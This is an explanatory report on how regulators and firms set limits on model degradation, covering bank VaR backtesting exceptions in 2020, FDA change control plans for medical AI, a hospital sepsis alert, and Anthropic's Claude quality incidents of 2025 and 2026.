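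The current rules are stricter in the amber zone, where the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement. They also require an individual trading desk to stop using its model and calculate capital with a standard formula if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. This limit is lenient, because on the 99% test alone, a desk whose 99% VaR really covers only 95% of days would keep its model about half the time.

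A second test for desks compares the daily profit or loss that the risk model calculates with the figure from the bank's main pricing systems. It also has green, amber and red zones. A desk is in the red zone if the rank correlation between the two series is below 0.70, or if their distributions differ too much. Because the test learns from every trading day and doesn't depend on rare losses, it can reveal in a calm year that the model is missing a risk, before that risk causes an exception.

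### The exceptions of March 2020

When COVID-19 reached Europe and America in early 2020, many prices moved more in a single day than they had during the financial crisis of 2008. On 16 March, the VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect in American shares, rose by 24.9 points. During the 2008 crisis, it rose by more than 7.0 points on only 1% of days.

Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, used confidential data that banks had given the US Federal Reserve. The nine systemically important American banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. If their models had been correct, the expected total for all nine would have been between five and six. That quarter alone put the average bank in the yellow zone, and each exception would count for about a year. Positions linked to corporate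 credit contributed to 50 of the 57 exceptions, and positions linked to interest rates contributed to 32.

The trade publication Risk.net, in *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1*, reports a lower total for eight banks. Wells Fargo had eight breaches, Bank of America and JP Morgan had seven each, and BNY Mellon had none. Part of the difference arises because Risk.net counted actual losses, while the Federal Reserve's count uses hypothetical results, which assume that the bank kept the previous evening's positions all day. Hypothetical results are a fairer test of a model that forecasts the risk of those positions, because profits from the day's trading can hide a bad forecast. Even so, actual losses were more than four times VaR on some days.

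At the Dutch bank ABN Amro, six exceptions raised the factor from 3 to 3.5, and the capital charge for market risk rose by 57% in three months, according to *Six VAR breaches at ABN Amro in Q1*. The higher factor can explain an increase of at most 17%, so most of the rise had other causes, probably including a higher VaR after the model took in the new data.

### How supervisors discounted them

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, acted on 30 March. Its *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) still required banks to count exceptions and raise the factor, but let them subtract the resulting increase in their VaR-based requirement from a separate capital requirement for risks that VaR leaves out. In the PRA's example, a bank starts with four exceptions, a VaR-based requirement of 1,000 and a separate requirement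 of 400. At ten exceptions, the VaR-based requirement rises to 1,333 and the separate one falls to 67, so the total stays at 1,400. The separate requirement could not fall below zero, so the relief was limited for banks whose separate requirement was small.

The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, used a similar offset. On 16 April, the ECB (2020) temporarily lowered a different part of the factor, one that supervisors set themselves to compensate for possible underestimates of risk. The cut was meant to cancel out the increase from new exceptions, and the ECB promised to review it after six months.

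EU law at the time gave supervisors less freedom to disregard exceptions directly than the Basel standards did. *Regulation (EU) 2020/873* (2020) changed this in June. It let supervisors exclude exceptions that occurred in 2020 and 2021 "in exceptional circumstances and in individual cases", provided that the exceptions did not result from deficiencies in the model. The PRA then ended its own scheme on 30 September, as it announced in its *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020).

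American regulators first capped each bank's factor at its earlier value. They later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March, whatever its cause. Abboud and colleagues estimate that this prevented a $3.3 billion increase in capital requirements. Australia's regulator also let banks disregard exceptions from March and April, according to PwC's *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 on global market risk management*.

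These measures differ in leniency. The British approach removed the penalty but kept the exceptions on record, and the PRA told banks to keep analysing them. The EU amendment required a judgement on the cause in each case. The American exclusion required no such judgement, so it was the easiest to apply, but it could also clear a bank whose model was faulty.

### Was the fault in the market or in the models?

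The argument for relief is that supervisors want the add-on to make a bank fix a bad model, but these exceptions came from the market, which no bank could fix. Abboud and colleagues tested this by running several simple VaR models on a portfolio split equally among American shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best one was a GARCH model, which raises its estimate of volatility after every large price move. Even with fresh data and daily updates, it had six exceptions in the quarter, close to the banks' average of 6.3 on much more complicated portfolios.

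Relief also kept the crash from raising banks' capital requirements twice. The crash had already raised VaR, and the exceptions would then have raised the factor that multiplies it. Lazar and Zhang, in *Market Risk Measurement*, argue that the many exceptions would normally have led to inflated capital requirements. A bank that needs more capital after heavy losses may also cut its trading just when markets are short of buyers. Regulators call rules with this effect procyclical. The ECB said it granted relief partly to keep banks trading.

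On the other hand, risk models are meant for such days. A VaR model that works only in calm markets warns of losses too late. If supervisors waive the penalty in every crash, it applies mainly to errors in quiet years, which do less damage. Banks that expect a waiver also have less reason to build models that react quickly.

The simulations by Abboud and colleagues also support this side. When the GARCH model received its data a week late and kept its 2019 settings, it had 11 exceptions instead of six. Two models that estimated VaR from past returns, without adjusting for recent volatility, had nine each. Banks can correct slow updating, and Abboud and colleagues cite evidence that the models of individual trading desks were slow to take in new information that March. They also point out that banks tend to set VaR too high in normal times, which may have reduced their exceptions. The similarity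 between 6.3 and 6 is therefore weaker evidence of good models than it seems.

Anderson and Mawhirter (2023), in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, looked for patterns in the exceptions. If a model uses all the available information, its exceptions should be unpredictable. But exceptions over the previous ten business days and the level of the VIX both predicted later ones, and past exceptions became better predictors during the crisis. This suggests that the models weren't using all the available information. Chris Anderson also worked on the Federal Reserve study, so the two findings don't come from rival groups of researchers.

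Clustering also makes the zone probabilities unreliable, because the binomial formula assumes independent days. Ten exceptions in three weeks may all have one cause, and the 0.03% figure no longer applies. This is a good reason to doubt the automatic red-zone verdict, but the exceptions still matter, because a run of them is evidence that the model isn't adapting.

On this evidence, both explanations are partly right. Even a fast model would have put an average bank in the yellow zone, so a full penalty would have punished banks for exceptions they couldn't avoid. But some exceptions were probably avoidable, and excluding a whole period excused those too. Cancelling the extra capital while still requiring an explanation for every exception looks like a better compromise, especially if the rules state in advance which market conditions trigger the relief.

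The EU amendment required the European Commission to report by the end of 2021 on whether supervisors should have the same power in future crises. *FRTB Special report 2020* (2020), also from Risk.net, says the ECB's head of bank supervision wanted lawmakers to leave such decisions to supervisors. It also warns that backtesting would remain a problem under the newer Basel rules, even though expected shortfall would remove some of the double charging.

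### Impact tolerances, from outages to wrong answers

UK regulators also require a limit that has to hold under severe stress. Each financial firm must identify its important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each one, the maximum disruption it considers tolerable. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that the firm maps the people, systems and suppliers a service depends on, then tests whether the service would stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The transition period ended in 2025, so firms now have to meet their tolerances.

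A bank might set an impact tolerance of four hours for a loss of card payments. If a cyberattack stops payments for six hours, the bank can't excuse the extra two by saying the attack was unusual, because the tolerance exists for such events. In this respect an impact tolerance is stricter than the Basel backtest was in 2020. It is looser in that each firm chooses its own limit, while the Basel Committee set one scale for all banks.

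Shelby objects that firms usually define disruption as an outage. An AI model can keep answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, which Shelby calls silent degradation. One example is a lender that expands to a new group of customers. Its credit model scores every application promptly, but the scores fit the new customers badly. Because the service never goes down, a tolerance measured only in hours of outage is not breached.

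The proposal, published in July 2026, would extend impact tolerances to cover correctness. A firm would decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before the service counts as failed. It would watch for changes in the incoming data and regularly test the model on cases with known answers. If correctness fell below the threshold, the firm would switch to a fallback.

Shelby suggests no thresholds and tries the framework only on invented examples. A usable tolerance would probably need both a size and a duration, such as "no more than 5 points above the baseline error for longer than two days". Checking it would also be harder than checking a tolerance for outages. An operator can time an outage directly, but detecting a rise in errors may take hundreds of labelled cases, and in lending the labels arrive months late. If detection takes a week, the operator will learn too late that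 a two-day tolerance has been exceeded. Test cases with known answers reveal a rise in errors sooner, but they would miss errors on the new group of customers in Shelby's example unless they included similar applicants.

The proposal is more concrete about fallbacks. Shelby sorts AI components by how important they are to a service and whether the firm could manage without them. A customer-service chatbot is "degradable" if a staffed call centre can take over. If the firm later cuts the call centre because the chatbot works so well, the documented fallback no longer exists. Similarly, a bank that deletes its rules for spotting suspicious payments after replacing them with an AI model has nothing to switch to when the model fails. Shelby wants firms to staff their fallbacks, practise using them, and treat any fallback that doesn't work as a serious finding in itself.

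The proposal is hardest to apply when a firm rents its model from an outside provider. The provider may change the model without notice, and the firm can't inspect it. Shelby leaves open whether the firm or the provider should be responsible for monitoring the model.

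## Medical AI: limits agreed with the regulator before the model changes

American makers of medical devices generally have to submit a device to the FDA again before releasing a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This stops careless updates but also slows useful ones. A model can improve by training on data from the patients it is used on, and Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that approving only "locked" models gives up this advantage.

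In December 2022, Congress gave makers a way to avoid repeated reviews, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes its intended changes in advance, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

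- a description of each planned change and of the performance the changed device should reach;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

The FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance describes the plan in the same terms. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then ask for a seizure or an injunction.

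The maker and the FDA negotiate the limit. The maker proposes the acceptance criteria, and the FDA can ask for changes. If they can't agree, the FDA may still authorise the device without a plan, and the maker then has to submit every significant change to the FDA for review.

### A plan for a patient monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the software detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA writes the baseline as y% and the margin as z%, and leaves the maker to fill in both.

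Suppose the original model detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 3 points. The maker runs both versions on the same recordings, and they disagree on 6% of the episodes. If the retrained model detects as many episodes as the original, the maker needs about 260 episodes to show that any true loss is below 3 points. If its detection rate is 1 point lower, the maker needs about 580. A maker with only 300 recorded episodes would have to reject a model with that 1-point loss, even though the measured loss is well inside the margin.

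If the retrained model meets both criteria, the maker updates the labelling, informs users and releases it. If it doesn't, the FDA expects the maker to record the failure and not make the change. The maker may run the test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. A retest is reasonable when, say, a damaged file spoiled the first test, but repeated testing can eventually let a bad model through. The FDA therefore wants makers to keep test data away from the people developing the model, and asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it.

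In another version of the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The plan doesn't mention this improvement or include a method for testing it, so the maker needs a new submission to advertise the new ability.

China's medical regulator, the NMPA, uses statistical significance to decide which retrained models it has to review. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, new training data counts as a major change if the model's performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Otherwise, the maker handles the change within its own quality system. Comparing each model with the registered version keeps the baseline fixed. However, a significance test can miss a serious loss if there are few test cases, and with many it can flag a trivial change, even an improvement. Setting the limit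 as a margin in points, as in the FDA's example, avoids this problem.

### Where the acceptance criteria come from

Makers can justify a criterion by comparing their device with an earlier one or with clinicians, or by working out what its errors would do to patients. Comparison with an earlier device fits the FDA's most familiar route to market, the 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on sale.

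ContaCT, which the FDA allowed onto the market in 2018, shows how the other two work. It examines CT scans of the brain's blood vessels and alerts a specialist if it suspects that a large vessel is blocked. Its maker compared its results with neuroradiologists' readings of the scans. Feng and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% (the share of scans without a blockage that the software correctly leaves unflagged). Specialists were also alerted significantly sooner than under usual care.

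Shrestha (2025), in *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria*, collected 2,217 criteria from the FDA's public summaries of AI devices and found that the median criterion was 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. These figures are a rough guide, because language models extracted them and Shrestha checked only a sample.

If ContaCT had to prove that both figures were above 80%, the lower end of each 95% interval would have to clear that line. For a measured sensitivity of 87%, the condition is

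1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / n) < 0.07,

which takes about 90 scans with a blockage. The specificity result needs about 50 scans without one. These are the smallest numbers with which ContaCT's results would pass. A maker who expected a true sensitivity of 87% would be wise to collect about 180 scans with a blockage, because with only 90 the device would fail about half the time.

Judging whether 80% is good enough requires counting the errors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scans show a blockage. At its measured performance, ContaCT would miss 13 blockages and raise 99 false alerts. A device exactly at 80% on both measures would miss 20 and raise 180 false alerts. If a radiologist promptly reads every scan anyway, a miss loses only the time that an alert would have saved. A miss does much more harm if the staff have come to rely on the alert. The FDA asks makers which clinical considerations they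 used to set their criteria, but gives no general formula for turning missed diagnoses into a percentage.

Comparison with clinicians is also limited, because clinicians can be wrong. The FDA asks how many clinicians took part, what their qualifications were and how the maker settled disagreements. It also asks whether they might make the same errors as the software. If both overlook the same faint blockages, the software's measured sensitivity will be too high.

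In practice, makers often choose the number before they have reasons for it. Shrestha, a partner in a consultancy that guarantees an FDA submission within three months, advises them to start with a guess, such as 80% for sensitivity, and then look for evidence to support it. Shrestha ranks a requirement the FDA has already set for that type of device as the best support, followed by the public summary of a predicate, and puts expert opinion last. This is a practical way to reach a number the FDA will accept, but it relies mostly on what earlier devices have achieved, much as MLPerf's 99% relied on what compression could achieve.

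The median measured sensitivity in Shrestha's collection is 89.6%, almost 10 points above the median criterion. A typical device could therefore lose nearly that much sensitivity in an update and still meet its launch criterion. Shrestha also suggests that makers who know only a predicate's measured sensitivity should subtract 10 points to set their own criterion. If a new device only just met that criterion, and the next maker used it as a predicate in the same way, sensitivity could fall 20 points over two generations. The rule of thumb doesn't prevent this, though the FDA reviews each device and could refuse it.

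### Five small losses

The same thing can happen within one device if the baseline moves with every update. With a 2-point margin, five updates can lose a total of 10 points even if each passes a correct non-inferiority test. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials. Feng and colleagues argue that the risk is greater with software because makers can change it quickly and cheaply, and can choose their next proposal after seeing how the last one did.

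The maker can cause harm without intending to. It might drop some inputs to make the device cheaper or simpler, or repeatedly fit the model too closely to its training data. Feng and colleagues also mention that a maker might deliberately keep changing the device to make it hard for competitors to compare their products with it.

In the simulations, an update could be at most 5 points worse in sensitivity or specificity and had to be better in at least one of them. A series of updates can easily meet the second condition while performance creeps downward. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the next did the reverse, so both measures were 1.25 points lower after two updates.

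The table gives specificity under five approval rules. The sensitivity results were similar.

| Rule | Proposals slowly get worse: final result | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve: final result | Model retrained on growing data: average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.2% | 92.8% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% | 87.9% |
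| Compare with the original | 77.8% | 74.9% | 88.4% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% | 85.8% |

When the proposals slowly got worse, comparing each one only with the last approved version led to a loss of almost 7 points. Comparing each one with the original prevented most of that loss, but this rule did badly in the second simulation, where the early proposals were real improvements. Under it, a model that has risen from 70% to 80% can fall to 65% and still be within 5 points of the original.

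Comparing a proposal with *every* version approved so far prevents both kinds of loss. Apart from statistical errors, no update can then be more than one margin worse than the best earlier version. Feng and colleagues run the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stop at the first failure. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals, which in their simulations could not exceed 0.2 within a window of 15 time points. If there is one proposal at each point and the limit is divided evenly among them, each is allowed about a 1.3% chance of wrongful approval, compared with 5% under the simpler rules.

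Comparing each update with every earlier version also delays good updates. In the third simulation, a maker retrained its model on a growing set of patients. This strict rule approved about two updates on average, compared with 38 when everything was approved. The final models were almost equally good, at 95.4% and 95.8%, because the maker eventually proposed an improvement large enough to prove. But averaged over the whole period, specificity was 7 points lower under the strict rule than when everything was approved, and sensitivity was almost 10 points lower. Much of that loss comes from testing updates at all, since the strict rule lost only about 2 points compared with the rule that looks only at the last version.

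The loss was also about 2 points when every proposal was a large improvement. Feng and colleagues write that one of their strict rules ended 4% behind the simple rule in that simulation, but their table gives both a final result of 80.2%. The loss again came from delay. For a test that screens healthy people, a delay of a few months is probably acceptable in exchange for protection against creep. It is harder to accept if the current version is missing strokes that the new one would find.

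The FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the last modified version. This stops a device from gradually falling far below its original performance, but it can still lose later improvements. If each comparison allows a 2-point drop, a model that has improved from 70% to 80% could fall to 68% over six updates and pass both comparisons every time. In an appendix, the FDA asks more broadly how the maker will compare an update with "previously validated versions, including the original". A maker who compared each update with all of those versions would catch this decline.

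The law also requires a maker that uses a rival's device as its predicate to compare its own device with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made under the plan. Updates under the plan therefore neither lower nor raise the standard for the next product. If the FDA clears an updated version in a later submission, that version can serve as a predicate too.

All these comparisons assume that the patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a population in which the ranking of the models kept changing. Every proposal was worse than the current model on average, but looked better at certain times. The strict rule approved some of them, and average specificity ended up 2.4 points lower than if the maker had never updated the model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explores approval rules for such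 shifts. Feng and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard, in which experts thoroughly review the device every couple of years and the automatic rule handles updates in between.

### When the patients change and the model does not

A change control plan mainly governs what the maker does to the model, but a model can also get worse because the patients change. This happened at the University of Michigan's hospital in spring 2020. The hospital used an alert from the records company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As COVID-19 patients arrived, the alert began giving false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues, who described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee decided to switch the alert off. Finlayson and colleagues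 mention no limit set beforehand in their short account, so the committee appears to have used its judgement at the time.

A limit on sensitivity alone would not have helped, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the alert goes off for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. Of these 135 alerts, 30% are correct. If fevers from a virus double the false alarms, there are 230 alerts and only 17% are correct. Sensitivity is still 80%, but staff have 95 more false alarms to deal with while the hospital is under strain, and they may start to ignore true alerts.

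Switching the alert off stops the 40 true warnings as well as the false ones. The hospital then falls back on staff to watch for sepsis without the software.

A hospital could set a limit on the number of sepsis alerts per 100 patients, which it can check every day without knowing which patients had sepsis. But the number would also rise if sepsis became more common, when the alerts would be especially useful. Exceeding the limit should therefore trigger only a warning, and doctors could then review a random sample of the alerts. If the share of correct alerts had fallen below a second limit, the hospital would have a reason, agreed on before the crisis, to switch the system off.

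The FDA wants makers to monitor updated devices in use, and asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. On 30 September 2025, it requested public comment on the wider question of how AI-enabled devices perform after release (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The comment period ended on 1 December. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA notes that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as patients and clinical practice change.

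The FDA asked makers and hospitals what triggers a closer look at a device, how they define degradation in real use and how they respond to it. It was especially interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use. It offered no definition or threshold, and said the request was neither draft nor final guidance. A separate revision of the FDA's quality rules for device makers, effective 2 February 2026, brings those rules closer to the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones, so the revision is unlikely to settle how much degradation is acceptable.

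### Outcomes that arrive late, and treatment that changes them

A serious objection to any limit on performance in real use is that, as in lending, the right answers may arrive too late or never. Feng and colleagues give the example of GRAIL's blood test for cancer. The study of that test counted a cancer if a doctor diagnosed it within 30 months. If a company updated such a test every three months, it would release ten new versions before it had complete results for the first.

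Treatment causes a different problem, because it can prevent the event that the alert predicted. Suppose 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, an alert flags 80 of them, and early treatment prevents it in 40 of those. The hospital records 60 cases, of which the alert flagged 40. Its measured sensitivity is 67%, although it identified 80% of the patients at risk, and the 40 successes look like false alarms. More effective treatment would lower the measured sensitivity further. If the maker retrained the model on these records, it would learn to rate similar patients as low risk.

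This can also distort the comparison between an old version and a new one. If the old version is in use while the new one runs silently, doctors treat only the patients that the old one flags. When treatment prevents the predicted outcome, the records no longer show that the old version was right. The new version's correct predictions stay in the records for patients that it alone flags, because those patients aren't treated. An update could therefore look better than the current version without being better.

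Feng and colleagues analyzed only software that makers evaluate on predictive accuracy, and left out software that recommends treatment. Even then, accuracy is hard to measure when the software predicts an event that doctors then try to prevent. Some devices can instead be checked against something that treatment can't change. For example, a blocked vessel is visible on the scan whatever doctors do afterwards, so experts can label a sample of recent scans within days.

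When outcomes take a long time to appear, Feng and colleagues suggest time-dependent measures. A maker could first check how many cancers the blood test had flagged among those diagnosed within six months, then repeat the check at 12 and 30 months. The six-month figure would be available sooner, but it would be a poor measure of how well the test detects slow-growing cancers.

Another option, which the FDA also asked about, is to monitor the model's inputs and outputs. This requires no waiting and might have given an early sign of trouble in Michigan. But like other monitoring without labels, it can't show whether a change is harmful.

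Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would measure accuracy directly, since no alert would affect their treatment. Few hospitals could justify that once they believe the alerts save lives. Measuring accuracy is much easier before launch, when a hospital can run the software silently for a few months and record which patients it would have flagged. Since no one acts on the alerts during that time, this gives an undistorted baseline for the patients the hospital has in those months.

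## Claude's drops in quality in 2025 and 2026, and what graded alerts would have shown

A company that runs a language model seldom learns whether an answer was good, because most users read it and move on, whereas a hospital usually finds out eventually whether a patient had sepsis. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has millions of users and the original models to compare with, but it still needed weeks to explain two drops in quality, one in the summer of 2025 and one in the spring of 2026. Both times, users noticed the drop before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic decides for itself how much worse Claude may get, and its accounts of the two incidents don't give a numerical limit.

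### Three faults in the summer of 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and customers reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), answers should be equally good whichever chips or service a customer uses. Between August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some answers worse.

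The longest-lasting problem was a routing fault. On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would allow prompts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across the available servers, unintentionally sent many more ordinary prompts to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

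On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on its Google chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The last fault was in a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one at random from the likely ones. On Google's chips, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. As a result, the steps could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out of the draw. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed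 the workaround, which had also been hiding a worse problem. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). Whether it did so also depended on which operations ran before or after the shortcut, and on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. This followed the proven-safety rule, and it took little effort because the older code still existed. Anthropic also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of speed.

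### Why the tests and the complaints showed so little

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, engineers try the model themselves, and a small "canary" group of users gets the change. Anthropic gives several reasons why these checks weren't enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the mistake may not affect its score on a benchmark that grades only the final result. The evaluations were also noisy. And privacy rules limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, so they often couldn't look at the bad answers.

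A fault that affects few requests barely moves the average. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose accuracy was 40% on the wrong servers and 80% on the right ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, average accuracy falls by 0.32 points, and detecting that reliably takes about 245,000 test questions per run. In the worst hour, it would have fallen by 6.4 points, which takes about 600 questions per run to detect reliably.

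Complaints have the same weakness. If users complain about 1% of ordinary answers and 10% of misrouted ones, the overall complaint rate in early August rises from 1% to 1.07%. That increase would be hard to distinguish from normal variation, as Anthropic says the early reports were. With 16% of answers misrouted, the complaint rate would more than double, to 2.4%.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect this with the load-balancing change, which looked routine. By then each of the three faults was producing different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

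Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and completed it on Bedrock on 18 September. In its first public notice, recorded at the time by the software developer Willison (2025) in *Model output quality*, Anthropic said that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours and that the same problem had affected Opus 4. In a later notice, which Willison also quotes, it said that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected for almost a month. This was accurate as a count of requests, and Anthropic published the 30% figure for Claude Code users about a week later.

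Many users suspected that Anthropic had been saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. Anthropic denied this, saying it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The routing fault is consistent with that denial, although a routine change in how the system handles load made the fault much worse.

### A trade-off, a bug and a word limit in 2026

The second incident came from changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced about a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

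Anthropic made the first change on purpose. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic changed the default to "medium". In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the program and, when users complained, made the setting easier to find. Most users stayed on medium, but enough users objected that Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and called the March change "the wrong tradeoff".

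Anthropic measured a degradation, judged it acceptable and released the change, so no test failed in the sense used in the braking and hospital examples. Its customers turned out to tolerate less. One possible reason is that an average over many tasks hides a large loss on the difficult ones. If nine tasks in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses 20 points, the average falls by only 2 points, but a developer who uses the tool mainly for difficult work gets the full loss. That most users kept the new default is weak evidence that they liked it, since people tend to leave defaults alone.

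The second change was meant to make resuming an idle Claude Code session cheaper and faster, without affecting quality. During a long task, Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can take into account why it made each edit. Anthropic keeps recent conversations in a cache, a temporary store that saves processing them again, but removes them after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after more than an hour, the system would have to process the whole conversation again. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once at that point, leaving less to process. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn of the session. The model became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits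 unusually fast.

This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code every day. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. A single test on a known bug is weak evidence of how often such a reviewer would raise false alarms.

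The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, the text that Claude Code sends to the model with every request. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so when Anthropic released the model on 16 April, the company instructed it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

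Anthropic doesn't give the size of that evaluation or a margin of error. When a team runs many evaluations, one can show a drop by chance, but a similar drop on two models is less likely to be due to chance. Under the proven-safety rule with a tolerance of, say, 2%, the earlier, narrower tests might well have been too small for the change to be approved.

The lower default and the reasoning bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. The word limit took effect six days after Anthropic fixed the bug. A user could therefore have had a bad month, a normal week and then a few more bad days, depending on the model and on how often sessions sat idle.

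### What users held against Anthropic

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and several said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic's early responses had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) makes the more practical criticism that developers need a signal during the problem, not just a thorough explanation weeks later. A developer who knows on the first day that a tool is unreliable can check its work more carefully or switch to another one.

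The outside measurements vary in quality. Nolan cites the head of a security firm who said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security issues and task completion rates, but a single percentage for three different measures is hard to interpret. Nolan also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are nearly identical and compare different models, so they are not evidence of a decline that spring. An audit by Stella Laurenzo is more informative because it draws on 6,852 logged sessions with 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Those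 changes fit a lower effort setting and missing reasoning, though a change in the kind of work people gave Claude could have contributed.

InfoQ also reports two complaints that Anthropic's account doesn't cover. Some users said that Claude Code passed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected. Another found that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ treats that user's workaround as confirmation that such instructions reduce quality, but one person's impression of better output is weak evidence.

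The suspicion that Anthropic had made Claude worse to save money also returned. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that its API was recently available 98.95% of the time, well below the 99.99% common among cloud services. This shows that capacity was short, but not that Anthropic made Claude worse on purpose. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. That is easier to accept for the models than for the product, since Anthropic knowingly chose a default that scored lower in its own tests. Customers benefited from faster answers and lower usage, which would also have saved Anthropic computing power.

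### What Anthropic promised, and what happened later

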